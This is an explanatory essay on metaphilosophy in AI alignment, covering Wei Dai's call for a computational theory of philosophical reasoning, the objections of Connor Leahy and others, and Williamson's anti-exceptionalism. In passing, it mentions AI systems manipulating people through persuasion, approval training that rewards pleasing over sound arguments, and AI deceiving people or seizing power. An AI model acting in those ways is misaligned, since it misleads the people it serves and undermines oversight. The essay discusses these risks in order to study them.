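# What would count as progress toward a computational theory of philosophical reasoning

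## The proposal to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and how they ought to do it. Philosophers have mostly pursued it for its own sake, but a few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people intend, study it for a practical reason. They expect AI systems to act on answers to questions that no experiment settles, such as which theory of rational choice to follow or whether insects count morally, and they want a reason to trust those answers. They hope for a computational theory of philosophical reasoning, which would describe good philosophical reasoning exactly enough that a machine could follow the description or people could check a machine against it. Nobody has such a theory, and many people doubt that looking for one would be useful.

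The case for seeking a computational theory of philosophical reasoning comes mainly from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency. His 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from a working definition of philosophy as what people do with confusing questions, those they have no established method for answering. Such questions tend to arise when people face a situation that nothing they have learned covers. One of his examples is whether to torture one person to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye. Dai wrote that machine-learning systems extrapolate more or less at random when an input differs from their training data, while people can sometimes notice that they are confused and start to reason. That reasoning is painfully slow, though, and someone who spends a lifetime on one problem may still have little reason to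 be confident in the answer.

Dai thinks a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale. He often discusses an AI that serves its user faithfully while events move very fast. It has to decide which alliances to join, whether to modify itself and how to treat other AIs that may have interests of their own. These decisions depend on philosophical questions, and the user may be bad at philosophy.

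In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, also from 2019, Dai listed the ways such a future might still go well. People could solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers. They could "solve metaphilosophy", meaning understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or they could have the AI learn philosophy from humans, real or simulated. Others had since suggested two more routes to him. People could halt technological progress and then reflect for thousands or millions of years, or AIs could defer to their users, if enough of those users care about getting philosophy right. Dai expected something to go wrong on every route, because of competition, failures of coordination and the risk that clever machines might easily corrupt human values. Solving metaphilosophy would particularly help prevent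 that corruption, since an AI that had the theory could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

One reader suggested in the comments that people build a deferential AI first and have it help with the theory, which could only make the work easier. Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people have made little headway on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI will probably not help much either, at least compared with how far it speeds up technology. The reader saw no reason to believe this. Part of Dai's further argument was that developers will spend more on technical skill than on philosophical skill because the market pays for it. That is a reason to expect AI to be worse at philosophy than at technical work, but it does not show that an AI with mediocre philosophical skill would be useless as an assistant.

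### A standard for reasoning, as against a description of it

A theory of philosophical reasoning could be descriptive or prescriptive (normative). A descriptive theory would describe how philosophers reason, and a prescriptive theory would set out how they ought to reason. The same distinction applies to reasoning about probability. After a coin has landed heads five times in a row, many people expect tails. A psychologist can describe and explain that expectation, but we need the probability calculus to show that it is a mistake.

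Dai wants the prescriptive theory. In the discussion under his 2023 essay *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a commenter proposed that philosophy is one more social and intellectual process, so a good enough theory of psychology and society would explain it. Dai replied that he was interested in how philosophical reasoning "ideally ought to work", as decision theory studies how people should choose. He granted that a descriptive theory would probably be a useful first step, but it could not be the goal, because humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognise good philosophy.

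His evidence for that last claim comes from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of you. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if you were expected to take both. The contents are now fixed. Dai thinks you should take only the opaque box, and he cites the popularity among professional philosophers of taking both as a sign of how badly the profession reasons. A machine that learned to reason as philosophers do would presumably learn the same error.

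The example supports his point less clearly than he supposes. Philosophers who take both boxes have serious arguments, and they could cite the popularity of that choice as a sign that the profession reasons well. Counting philosophers cannot settle which side is right. This is a good reason to want a standard that does not depend on what philosophers believe, but such a standard will be hard to get accepted, since each camp will be inclined to test it against its own verdict.

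### The comparison with mathematics and science

When a reader asked how anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy, Dai said he imagines having an understanding of what we are doing, or should be doing, when we do philosophy that is "on par with our current understanding" of doing mathematics or science, and ideally better.

Our understanding of mathematical reasoning comes from formal logic. Logicians fix an exact language, a list of axioms and a few rules of inference. One rule, for example, lets us derive "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. The axioms of set theory are enough to derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics in this way.

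Our understanding of mathematical reasoning is itself incomplete, which matters for the comparison. Logic provides a standard of correctness but very little guidance on how to find a proof, which theorems are worth proving, or why we should accept these axioms rather than others. Mathematicians therefore still need mathematical skill, even though they understand extremely well what a proof is. Kurt Gödel also showed that in any consistent system of this kind that is strong enough for arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted.

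For science Dai points to Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and it gives shorter programs more weight. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)). The weight of a string of observations x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x:

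M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability that the next observation is b, given x, is M(xb) / M(x), where xb is the string x followed by b.

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101, and a 20-bit program prints "01" forever. Another program prints "01" five times and then only 1s, and it needs 30 bits because it has to specify when to switch. Both fit the data perfectly. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so considering only these two, the method gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next digit is 0. As more data arrive, programs that predicted wrongly drop out of the sum. The formula therefore formalizes two things that scientists do informally, discarding refuted theories and preferring simple ones.

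Dai concedes that both formalisations are far from ideal or complete. Solomonoff induction has severe defects. No computer can carry out the full sum, because that would require knowing which programs will ever produce the right output, and no general procedure can determine this. Every hypothesis in the sum is a program, so the possibility that the world follows a process no program can carry out gets no weight, whatever the evidence. Dai linked his target to his older argument about the "apparent unformalizability" of induction as people actually practise it. His claim is therefore that mathematics and science have explicit accounts that are usable though flawed, while philosophy has none. He has challenged anyone who holds that philosophy is simply another science to produce philosophy's equivalent of Solomonoff induction.

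Dai also suggested that philosophical disputes may not end the way mathematical ones do. In mathematics, a proof settles the dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and repairing flaws. He likened this to the complexity class NP, which contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. In philosophy, every argument invites a counterargument, and every counterargument a reply, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every question. He therefore compared philosophy to a machine that may keep revising its output and never signals that it has finished. If he is right, a philosophical counterpart to the proof checker would have to judge a whole discussion, whose conclusion might still change, rather than a single finished argument.

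This makes the full target very demanding, and Dai does not insist on all of it. He would also count it as metaphilosophical work to find out what philosophical questions have in common, besides our lack of a method for them, or to find an explicit method for some of them. He allows that there may be no general method for every problem, but he thinks people clearly have some poorly understood way of making slow progress on a wide range of confusing problems, and that we could at least try to understand it.

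### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

The closest Dai has come to a theory is a three-part model in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. A reasoner proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, evaluates existing ones, and updates a hidden state in response to everything so far. The updated state changes how she proposes and evaluates from then on.

A student who has just learned about Newcomb's problem might argue for taking both boxes because the money is already in place, and whatever the opaque box holds, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than it does alone. She might then think of a rival argument. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000.

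Next she evaluates the rival argument, which relies on her choice being evidence about what the box contains. To test whether that is a sound way to choose, she imagines that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking. Taking up smoking would then be evidence that she has the gene, but abstaining would not protect her. The rival argument still seems to imply that she should abstain. That looks wrong to her, so she gives the argument less weight.

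Working through these cases also changes the student. She begins to notice, without trying, whether an act causes an outcome or only indicates it. She gets curious about how the predictor makes its predictions, and she thinks of a case that would not have occurred to her a week earlier, in which she plays a game against an exact copy of herself. She starts to ask what kind of chooser she would want to have been before the predictor looked at her. Eventually the smoking case seems less like the box case, and the argument she had come to trust less looks better again. Her essays from before and after contain different arguments, but neither essay shows what changed in her between them.

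Dai used the model to explain why imitating philosophers might fail. Evaluation looks like the easiest part for machine learning, since people can rate many existing arguments and a system can learn to predict the ratings. A computer could then search for the arguments with the highest predicted ratings, leaving out the other two parts. Dai gave this some chance of working. But the search would also find arguments that score well only because they exploit the system's mistakes, and the system's standards would be fixed at one stage of learning. If it had learned from our student's judgements in the first week, it would keep giving a low score to the argument she later came to respect. Dai wrote that without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, he could not see how to be confident that leaving out the other two parts would avoid disaster, especially in the long run.

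He also did not expect machine learning to capture those two parts. He thought there was too little data on proposing, because philosophers have left a great deal of text but it rarely captures the moments when someone had a new idea. He thought updating would be difficult to learn because nobody can observe the state that changes. He added that, with any imitation, people have no good way to tell whether the copy will eventually reach the same answers as the original process unless they already understand that process.

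A commenter on the essay suggested building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against held-out human reasoning. If the models' answers kept passing one another's checks as the models improved, people could start to trust them. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would think to test for a class not yet discovered. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969, illustrates his worry. A model that imitated the decision theorists of 1960 might have agreed with them on every case then known, and its makers would have had no reason to test it on problems involving predictors. If people cannot have a theory of philosophical reasoning, Dai would prefer to put excellent philosophers and AI researchers in a safe place, under no time pressure, and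 let them decide what to delegate.

One objection to the argument against imitation is that students learn philosophy from teachers whose hidden states they cannot observe either, so hidden states do not make learning impossible. Dai could answer that students start with much the same mental machinery as their teachers, while a neural network does not. That difference is a reason to doubt that imitation would work, but not a proof. Dai also made his argument in early 2019, before language models could hold a philosophical conversation. When a reader of the 2023 essay asked whether such models would turn out worse at philosophy than at other tasks, Dai said he was unsure and did not know how strong his earlier argument was.

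By then he had other reasons for caution. Even if a model learned good philosophy from its training text, users would have to know how to draw it out, for instance by choosing which philosophers it should emulate. Later training on human approval might replace good arguments with pleasing ones. Developers might also discover the weakness only after building the system, when their investors would not want to hear about it. These worries depend much less on what a network can learn than the three-part model does. They arise because the people in charge cannot recognise good philosophy, and would remain even if machine learning captured all three parts perfectly.

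### The record of work on method

Dai's positive argument for the project is historical. Since philosophy is so slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster ways of handling whole classes of problems, and he thinks people have already done this. They once used philosophy to answer individual questions about nature, and later used it to work out the scientific method. They also worked out logic for mathematics and decision theory for practical choices. The next step would be to apply philosophy to philosophical method instead of to philosophical problems one at a time.

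The precedents are real, but they are weakened by the fact that in both fields a successful practice came before the explicit theory that described it. Mathematicians had been proving theorems for more than two thousand years when Gottlob Frege published the first modern system of logic in 1879, and physics was very successful long before Solomonoff. Philosophy has no comparable record of agreed success for a theorist to work from. However, Dai needs a theory for a different purpose than a working mathematician does. Human mathematicians could manage without formal logic because they shared a trained sense of what counts as a proof. Someone deciding whether to trust a machine's reasoning cannot assume that the machine shares such a sense, so an explicit standard would be useful for that purpose even if it never helped philosophers think faster.

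The last step in the series is also circular in a way the earlier ones are not, because philosophy has to judge its own methods. The commenter who favoured a descriptive theory thought this manageable, because philosophers could use a rough theory of good reasoning to build a better one, just as programmers use the old version of a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) to compile the new one. The analogy suggests that philosophers could start from a crude theory, but it is less reassuring about errors, because a fault in the first version can carry over into later ones.

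### What Dai would count as success

Dai's fullest statement of the goal is in the 2023 comments. He wants a theory of ideal philosophical reasoning so that people can build AI that improves on human philosophy and whose reasoning many people trust because they believe the theory is right. However, people might reject a correct theory or accept a false one. Dai recognised at least the first risk, conceding that solving metaphilosophy might not help enough if many people could not recognise the solution. He hoped that the solution would look obviously correct once found, especially if no wrong solutions had become established by then.

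He has not claimed to be close to this goal. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* begins with how he came to the subject. An interest in science led him to the philosophy of science at about 15, to probability theory at 20 and to decision theory at 25, and he found the last two too hard to finish. At about 35 he asked where decision theory itself comes from, answered that it seems to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and turned to metaphilosophy. Ten years later he wrote that he was "not making much progress on it by myself", and that almost nobody had joined him. He described four acquaintances who took the problem seriously. One expected uploaded human minds to deal with philosophy after AI arrived. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. The third kept the subject in mind while working on other things. The fourth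 thought it important and neglected, but believed their own talents lay elsewhere. A commenter suggested that more people might join if he showed them concrete progress, and that a decade of regular reports would have won him at least a small following.

The question was still open in June 2026, when Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the leading systems' wisdom is bound to lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

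By that spring, Dai had written about the need for a theory on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. He wrote that the obstacles he sees to a good long-run future seem to require at least some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy, namely a solution to what the right way of deliberating about values is, so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. In 2023 he had asked only that it convince many people. On the forum, he also invited suggestions for getting around the problem.

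In another comment on the same forum, Dai called for more philosophers to take up the philosophical problems that bear on AI safety, but said that trying to solve them directly is very hard and probably not the best use of their time. He would rather have them make the problems legible, so that AI researchers, decision-makers and the public can see that they exist and why they matter.

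## The charge that the problem is too ill-defined to research

In 2023, Dai asked why almost nobody had joined him. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate who was then building a company, answered at length in the comments under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He wrote that he cared about the subject and had climbed much the same ladder of ever more abstract questions, but "jumped back down" when he decided that the upper rungs were mostly confused. His reasons, and a demand that another researcher put to Dai elsewhere, make up the charge that metaphilosophy is too ill-defined to research directly.

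The charge has four parts. The concept may be too broad to guide anyone. Abstract reasoning may go wrong without feedback from the world. There may be no correct way to do philosophy. And nobody may be able to point to anything good that metaphilosophy has produced. A person can hold any of these without the others, and answering each would take different evidence.

### A concept that covers everything

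Leahy complains that metaphilosophy is too broad, because people reach it, more or less by definition, when they think hard enough about any problem. He thinks a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion, though he allowed that Dai might be an exception. Another commenter saw the same fault in debates about whether we live in a simulation. The broadest version of that idea fits anything we could observe, so it gives us no reason to expect any particular observation. Only a narrower version could give us such a reason, but defenders of the idea switch between the two versions.

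*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* is open to this charge because it defines philosophical questions as those that lack an established method. Such questions may have little else in common, just as the illnesses that nobody can yet treat need not share a cause. One commenter, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, argued roughly that philosophy consists of whatever areas still lack agreed criteria of success, and that they may lack them for partly coincidental reasons.

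If the concept is too broad, we should expect people who want more metaphilosophy to disagree about what counts as doing it. That happened in a mid-2026 discussion on Dai's shortform, his page for brief remarks. A critic of the project said that Forethought was already doing a kind of metaphilosophy as part of its large-scale planning for advanced AI. A defender of the project did not think Forethought was doing what Dai meant. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the interview with Dai, discusses metaphilosophy by name, but hosting a discussion is different from doing research. Neither the critic nor the defender offered a test for deciding which work counts as metaphilosophy.

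Even the defender disliked the word "metaphilosophy", pointing out that Plato, Kant and the pragmatists all did metaphilosophy and that a theory about philosophy often turns out to be one more position within it. The defender admitted to not having tried very hard to find a better name. The suggested substitutes included "rigorous epistemology", "agent foundations" and "taking responsibility", which name quite different activities and do not show where the field ends.

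The critic in that discussion asked for a far narrower scope than solving every problem or finding a perfect ground truth for everything, not for people to abandon the subject. The critic feared that people might otherwise construct a problem with no solution, then use the missing solution to justify very costly policies, such as a pause in AI development. Dai does connect a pause to metaphilosophy. He wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some of the risks from AI probably cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One of his examples was that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. A pause that depends on such a solution would have no clear end if nobody can say what the solution would look like. But Dai also gave other reasons for a pause, including the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding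 consciousness, and the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands.

The defender replied that narrowing the scope too early forces people back into the assumptions they hoped to escape. Our rules of thumb for judging plans may be badly wrong, and if we also use them to decide which questions look tractable, we will keep choosing questions that fit those rules. The defender therefore wanted most people to work on what looks tractable and at least someone to work on the possibility that everyone has it wrong.

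This is a good argument against having everyone narrow their scope, but it doesn't help the person assigned to the broad problem decide what to do. It also fails to distinguish narrowing the question from narrowing the range of possible answers. A researcher can do the first without the second. For example, "What would a machine have to keep track of to judge an ongoing philosophical debate?" is a fairly narrow question, but asking it doesn't commit anyone to a view about what makes philosophy good.

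A definition that excludes some things, and that different people could apply in the same way, would count against the complaint about breadth. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom* attempts to give one. Its definition of philosophy starts from the study of confusing questions, much as Dai's does, but it defines wisdom more exactly, as a set of rules of thumb about other rules of thumb. These rules take a way of planning or drawing conclusions as input and predict what would happen in the real world to an agent who used it. Given the rule "believe whoever argues most fluently", for example, a wise person would predict that swindlers will soon exploit anyone who follows it.

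We could test whether people have this ability, and it is clearly different from skill at chess, for example. But writing a definition is easier than getting others to use it. A modest milestone would be for a dozen researchers, using the same definition, to agree on which of fifty projects are metaphilosophy. The dispute over Forethought suggests that they would not agree yet.

### Reasoning without contact with the world

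Leahy also thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check their conclusions against reality. He worried that such topics keep clever young people busy until they run out of funding. He expected building a company to clear up more of his own philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had done it successfully before.

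Leahy asked in return what anyone can make progress on without constant contact with reality. Physicists who want to understand the fundamentals build particle accelerators and space telescopes, and he argued that someone who wants to understand philosophy and the human condition should expect to do something equally hard, such as creating institutions or persuading people. He said that acting in the world had taught him more about everything from practical decisions to his own values than reading could have in the same time. But he did not name a philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way, which was half of what Dai had asked.

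Simple arithmetic supports Leahy's worry about long chains. If each step in an argument has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a 20-step argument has only a 36% chance of containing no mistake. But mathematicians build much longer arguments without experiments, and they are usually right, because other people can check every step. If checking raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, that chance rises to about 98%. It seems, then, that reasoners need some way of catching errors, and contact with the world is only one way. Dai hopes to find another for philosophy, so this part of the charge is partly an argument for his project. Leahy could still answer that philosophers, unlike the early mathematicians, have no working checks to start from.

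Another commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* held a milder view, that people learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback and then try them on questions about the mind. The commenter said this sometimes works, but that errors grow as people move further from the areas where they tested the rules. Dai asked for examples, and the commenter gave two.

One was the Dutch book, an idea from betting that philosophers now use to argue about rational belief. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and only one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers take the certain loss as a sign that her beliefs are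 inconsistent.

The commenter's other example was Socrates, who argued that virtue is probably the same in men and women because strength and health are. This borrowing is weaker than the first. The 20 cents are lost whatever we think about rationality, although philosophers still argue about what the loss proves. Socrates' argument works only if virtue resembles health in the relevant way, and someone who doubted the conclusion would also doubt the resemblance. A theory that let us predict which borrowings will hold up would be useful metaphilosophy, even if it did not cover everything.

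One participant answered Leahy with an example of a metaphilosophical question, whether philosophy's lack of grounding is inevitable or fixable. The example shows that metaphilosophy contains definite questions, which helps answer the complaint about breadth. It does much less to answer the complaint about feedback, since Leahy could agree that the question is metaphilosophical and still maintain that nobody will answer it by reflection. Another participant remarked that many people have looked for foundations for knowledge and failed, though not for lack of interest.

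In a separate discussion, someone who agreed with Leahy put Leahy's question to Dai again. Dai answered that people do seem to make progress without constant feedback, only very slowly, and that otherwise all philosophers must be wasting their time. He suggested that the lack of clear, quick feedback may be what makes a question philosophical. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would tell someone what to value for its own sake.

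The sceptic thought such questions would stay unsolved until someone found a way to get feedback on them. For instance, if we could build artificial brains and move our minds into them, we could try different designs and find out which physical features produce conscious experience. Dai doubted that this would end the argument, because some philosophers think conscious experience is an illusion. They would say the trials had only revealed which features make people *report* having experiences.

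The sceptic said that natural selection and cultural evolution provide slow feedback on values, and that the choice among whatever values survive is probably arbitrary. Dai asked what feedback supported that last claim. If none does, the claim fails the sceptic's own test, much as logical positivism failed its own. The positivists held that a statement has no factual meaning unless experience could verify it, and critics pointed out that experience could not verify this principle.

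Dai's reply answers the claim that questions without feedback can *only* have arbitrary answers, but not the more modest claim that people who try to answer such questions usually fail. The history of philosophy is evidence for the modest claim, and the sceptic cited that history in saying there is no consensus that philosophical methods have ever solved a major long-standing problem.

At the end of the exchange, Dai said that his own progress felt more like ordinary philosophy than like getting feedback from reality, and he linked to some of his essays. The sceptic read them and decided that they did incorporate feedback, so perhaps the two did not disagree much. The passages that persuaded the sceptic contain observations such as that people have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without a final answer, or that humans seem to care specially about their own place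 in the world. But nearly all philosophers start from observations like these. If such observations count as feedback from reality, the complaint about lacking feedback applies to almost no philosophy. It applies even to pure mathematics if only experiments and practical ventures count. Sceptics need a standard between the two, and nobody in these discussions proposed one.

### Whether there is a right way to do philosophy

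Leahy was also unsure that there is anything to solve. He thought there might be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people might make things up based on their prior beliefs and surroundings. But he allowed that there might be something deep to find, as there was with computation, where different ways of describing it turned out to be equivalent. A similar result for philosophical reasoning might change his mind. If researchers who started from different places produced descriptions of good philosophical reasoning that supported the same conclusions, it would be hard to maintain that each had made something up. If no metaphilosophy is correct, we should expect their descriptions to keep differing however carefully they think.

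A commenter took the doubt further, arguing that if metaphilosophy covers everything, then nobody can solve it, for reasons such as the halting problem (no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop). In that case, the commenter said, it makes no sense to call any philosophy good. Leahy disagreed, comparing philosophical methods to optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's settings during training. No optimiser is best for every problem, but some handle the problems people care about better than others. The commenter objected that "the problems people care about" already depends on a philosophy, and Leahy was happy to call his choice of problems arbitrary.

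Leahy had the better argument in this exchange, since the lack of a perfect method does not make all methods equally good. But the same point limits what follows from his doubt. If some ways of doing philosophy serve a given set of aims better than others, people can investigate which ones do, even if no aims are correct.

Dai agreed that there might be no right way to do philosophy and wished more people would study that possibility. Someone else argued that having no right way would make the work more important, because people could not leave the choice of method to AI. Usually we can delegate a question to a more capable mind because we expect it to be better at finding the right answer. If there is no right answer, greater capability does not help, and we would have to decide which ways of reasoning we endorse before delegating anything.

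Many people in AI safety think that a powerful mind could have almost any final goals. Another commenter warned that the same may be true of its starting beliefs and its decision theory. Suppose one AI system starts with odds of 1 to 100 that insects can suffer, and another starts with even odds. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if insects can suffer as if they cannot. The first ends up about 9% confident that insects can suffer, and the second about 91%. Neither has miscalculated, and if no starting odds are correct, making both systems cleverer would not show which to trust.

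Leahy called the argument about delegation "not an unreasonable position". It is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that there would be nothing to do if there were no correct method. However, it replaces Dai's search for a correct standard with work that is largely political, because there is nothing to discover and people have to work out which methods they endorse and then agree on them. The person who made the argument acknowledged that it assumed some shared notion of who "we" are.

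The reply also assumes that AI systems left to themselves would reason in ways we would reject. One commenter doubted this, arguing that some concepts are so simple and widely useful that most capable minds will probably arrive at them, whether or not they are objectively true, and that the ability to do philosophy may be among them. In that case, people could delegate a good deal to AI systems even if no method is correct. Neither side offered evidence about how such minds would develop.

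Another commenter suspected that Dai was mistaking indecision for uncertainty. Someone uncertain about a question with a right answer should keep investigating, but someone torn between two incompatible ways of reasoning has nothing more to discover and just has to choose. The commenter expected to be satisfied with whatever philosophy a successfully aligned AI learned from alignment researchers. But the commenter also said that the two states can feel alike, and without a way to tell them apart, choosing now could mean giving up on a question that has an answer.

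### What metaphilosophy has produced

Leahy said that good philosophy should make you stronger and let you improve the world. In his view, someone who had really solved metaphilosophy ought to be able to invent new forms of science very fast, persuade billionaires to help, and build organisations that last for generations. This is the most concrete milestone any of the sceptics offered.

It is a poor test of what Dai wants, though. Several religions have built institutions that lasted more than a thousand years, and they contradict one another on basic philosophical questions, so an institution's longevity is not good evidence that its founder's philosophy was right. Winning over billionaires shows that someone is persuasive, but Dai wants a theory mainly to tell persuasive arguments from good ones. New forms of science would be better evidence, because experiments would show whether they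 worked. But someone could reason very well about the moral standing of insects without becoming more powerful in any of these ways.

A researcher developing a theory of agency instead asked Dai for an in-depth account of what has gone most right in the world and how "metaphilosophical competence", or reasoning about consequences, had contributed to it. Without such an account, the researcher said, it was hard to trust metaphilosophy or even to know what it is.

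Dai did not accept the phrase. He keeps metaphilosophy apart from "philosophical competence", meaning skill at philosophy, and he answered about competence. He found it hard to think of really good examples, which he put down to how bad humans are at philosophy, but he offered five:

- the game theory of nuclear deterrence, which he thinks has helped to prevent large-scale war so far
- economics, through its influence on policies about property rights, markets and monopolies
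- analytic philosophers' success in asking important questions and setting out the plausible answers
- the attention that some philosophers and movements have given to moral uncertainty and to AI safety
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, which changed its strategy in response to arguments and evidence, though he thought it did so too slowly

He asked why a list like this was not enough. One reason is that a list does not show causation. Historians have many explanations for the absence of nuclear war, and we cannot rerun the Cold War without game theory to see whether it helped. The last two examples will impress only people who already agree with Dai about AI. The third is a success by philosophy's own standards, but a sceptic was asking for a success outside philosophy. Because Dai was answering about competence, nothing on the list is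 a product of metaphilosophy in his sense. The scientific method and formal logic, which he had cited in 2019, come closer to being such products.

Dai later remarked, not entirely seriously, that even inventing logic, mathematical proof and the scientific method may have been a mistake, because they sped up science and technology permanently but gave philosophy only a temporary boost. He wished that their inventors had solved metaphilosophy first.

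One critic thought that philosophy's products might be bad on balance, because intellectual elites have often been the keenest believers in communism, libertarianism and religion, while ordinary people took them less seriously. The critic suggested that the world might need less philosophy, just as it might be better off without technology for redirecting asteroids, which could also steer one towards Earth. Dai answered that careful, sceptical philosophy is different from intellectualism in general. That may be right, but to use the distinction as evidence, he would have to say which thinkers were careful before looking at how their ideas turned out. Otherwise he could too easily count the successful ones as careful.

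The researcher who asked for the account admitted that they had not yet produced an equivalent for the rival view that good outcomes come more from virtues than from careful reasoning. So neither side has the kind of case study the researcher wanted.

Dai could also say that metaphilosophy has few results because few people have tried. He has argued that we know progress on values is hard because philosophers have worked on them for a very long time, while metaphilosophy has had much less attention and might be easier than it looks. A sympathetic commenter on *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* gave reasons for the neglect that are unrelated to how well the problem is defined: money and social approval draw promising people into experimental work on making AI follow its users' intentions, and someone who chooses metaphilosophy instead needs savings and indifference to status.

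However, whether the field is neglected depends on what counts as metaphilosophy. If Plato and Kant were doing it, as Dai's defender said in 2026, then some of the best philosophers in history have worked on it and left no agreed theory. To exclude them, Dai would need the narrower definition his critics have been asking for.

Dai also argues that the work would be useful even if it failed, because the failure would show policymakers how hard the problem is. But researchers would also fail if the problem were too ill-defined to solve. Failure would support Dai's view that the problem is hard only if they had reached intermediate results they had specified beforehand, because those would show that there was something to make progress on.

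### Well enough defined, but not yet urgent

Some of Leahy's reasons for staying away from metaphilosophy would apply even if it were precisely defined. In 2023 he expected AI to kill everyone unless people made very rapid progress on government regulation and AI safety, and he put metaphilosophy among things that are "important, but not (as) urgent". He added that the field had no good institutions or funding, and that it sounded so strange to outsiders that arguing for it would reduce his credibility, which he would rather use to support practical proposals.

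He also wrote that policy, coordination, institution-building and metaphilosophy are closely linked and tractable, and that people could make compounding progress on them with a few more years or decades. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that there may be no problem to solve. His comments read better as suspicions about metaphilosophy and a firm judgement that other things should come first.

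Others have objected only to making the problem a priority. One alignment researcher told Dai that philosophical mistakes would probably do only modest damage over the next century or so of progress, and that Dai overestimated how far AI would speed up technology relative to philosophy. The researcher was not very confident of either claim and said that changing their mind could make them more enthusiastic about metaphilosophy. Another person thought the work could wait until after advanced AI arrives, if the AI's values can depend on what simulated humans would eventually conclude. The critic in the 2026 discussion guessed that philosophy and politics together could secure 80 to 90% of the value of the future, partly through moral trade, in which people with different values each concede what matters less to them.

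Dai disputes the priority as well. He told Leahy that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and that from a selfish point of view he is a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that is aligned only in a narrow technical sense. He also argued that a pause justified by the risk of AI deceiving people or seizing power would presumably end once researchers had solved that problem, so the faster they solved it, the less time would be left for improving human philosophy. Leahy replied that the pause would still provide a non-trivial amount of time. They disagreed about forecasts and political strategy, and a perfect definition of metaphilosophy would not have settled that.

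## The view that philosophy needs no special theory

Some people agree with Dai that AI systems will have to answer philosophical questions and that wrong answers could do great harm, but doubt that anyone needs a theory of philosophical reasoning first. People learn to do philosophy without one. If machines can do the same, it matters much less whether anyone can say exactly what metaphilosophy is.

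### Philosophy as one science among others

Timothy Williamson is an anti-exceptionalist about philosophy, which means he thinks it differs from the sciences no more than they differ from each other. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 series, he distinguished two meanings of "science". The narrow one is natural science, with its controlled experiments and measuring instruments, and the broad one is any systematic, critical inquiry that relies on evidence.

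Williamson thinks critics often shift from one sense to the other. They conclude that philosophy is not a serious form of inquiry because it is not like physics. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, since mathematics is not like physics either, and physicists depend on it. A hard-line defender of natural science once told Williamson that history is not a source of knowledge, after Williamson said that anyone who wants to know what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg should ask a historian, not a physicist.

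Williamson (2019) argued in *Armchair Philosophy* that philosophers also share methods with other researchers. His main example is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, but they have to accept the axioms without proof. Bertrand Russell, who tried to base mathematics on logic, concluded in 1907 that we tend to believe the axioms because we can see that their consequences are true, much as physicists believe a law because of what it explains. A philosopher can support a theory in the same way, by showing that a few simple principles explain many facts that had seemed unrelated.

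In Williamson's view, even thought experiments rely on an ability that people need every day. A philosopher who asks what would be true in an imagined case is using the same ability as someone who asks whether one choice would turn out better than another. People who often got such questions wrong would choose badly, so natural selection has favoured those who mostly get them right.

His account of progress relies on models. To explain why the numbers of foxes and rabbits keep rising and falling, biologists write equations in which more rabbits feed more foxes and more foxes eat more rabbits. The equations leave out hunters and grass and allow fractional numbers, such as 199.5 rabbits, but they correctly predict the general pattern.

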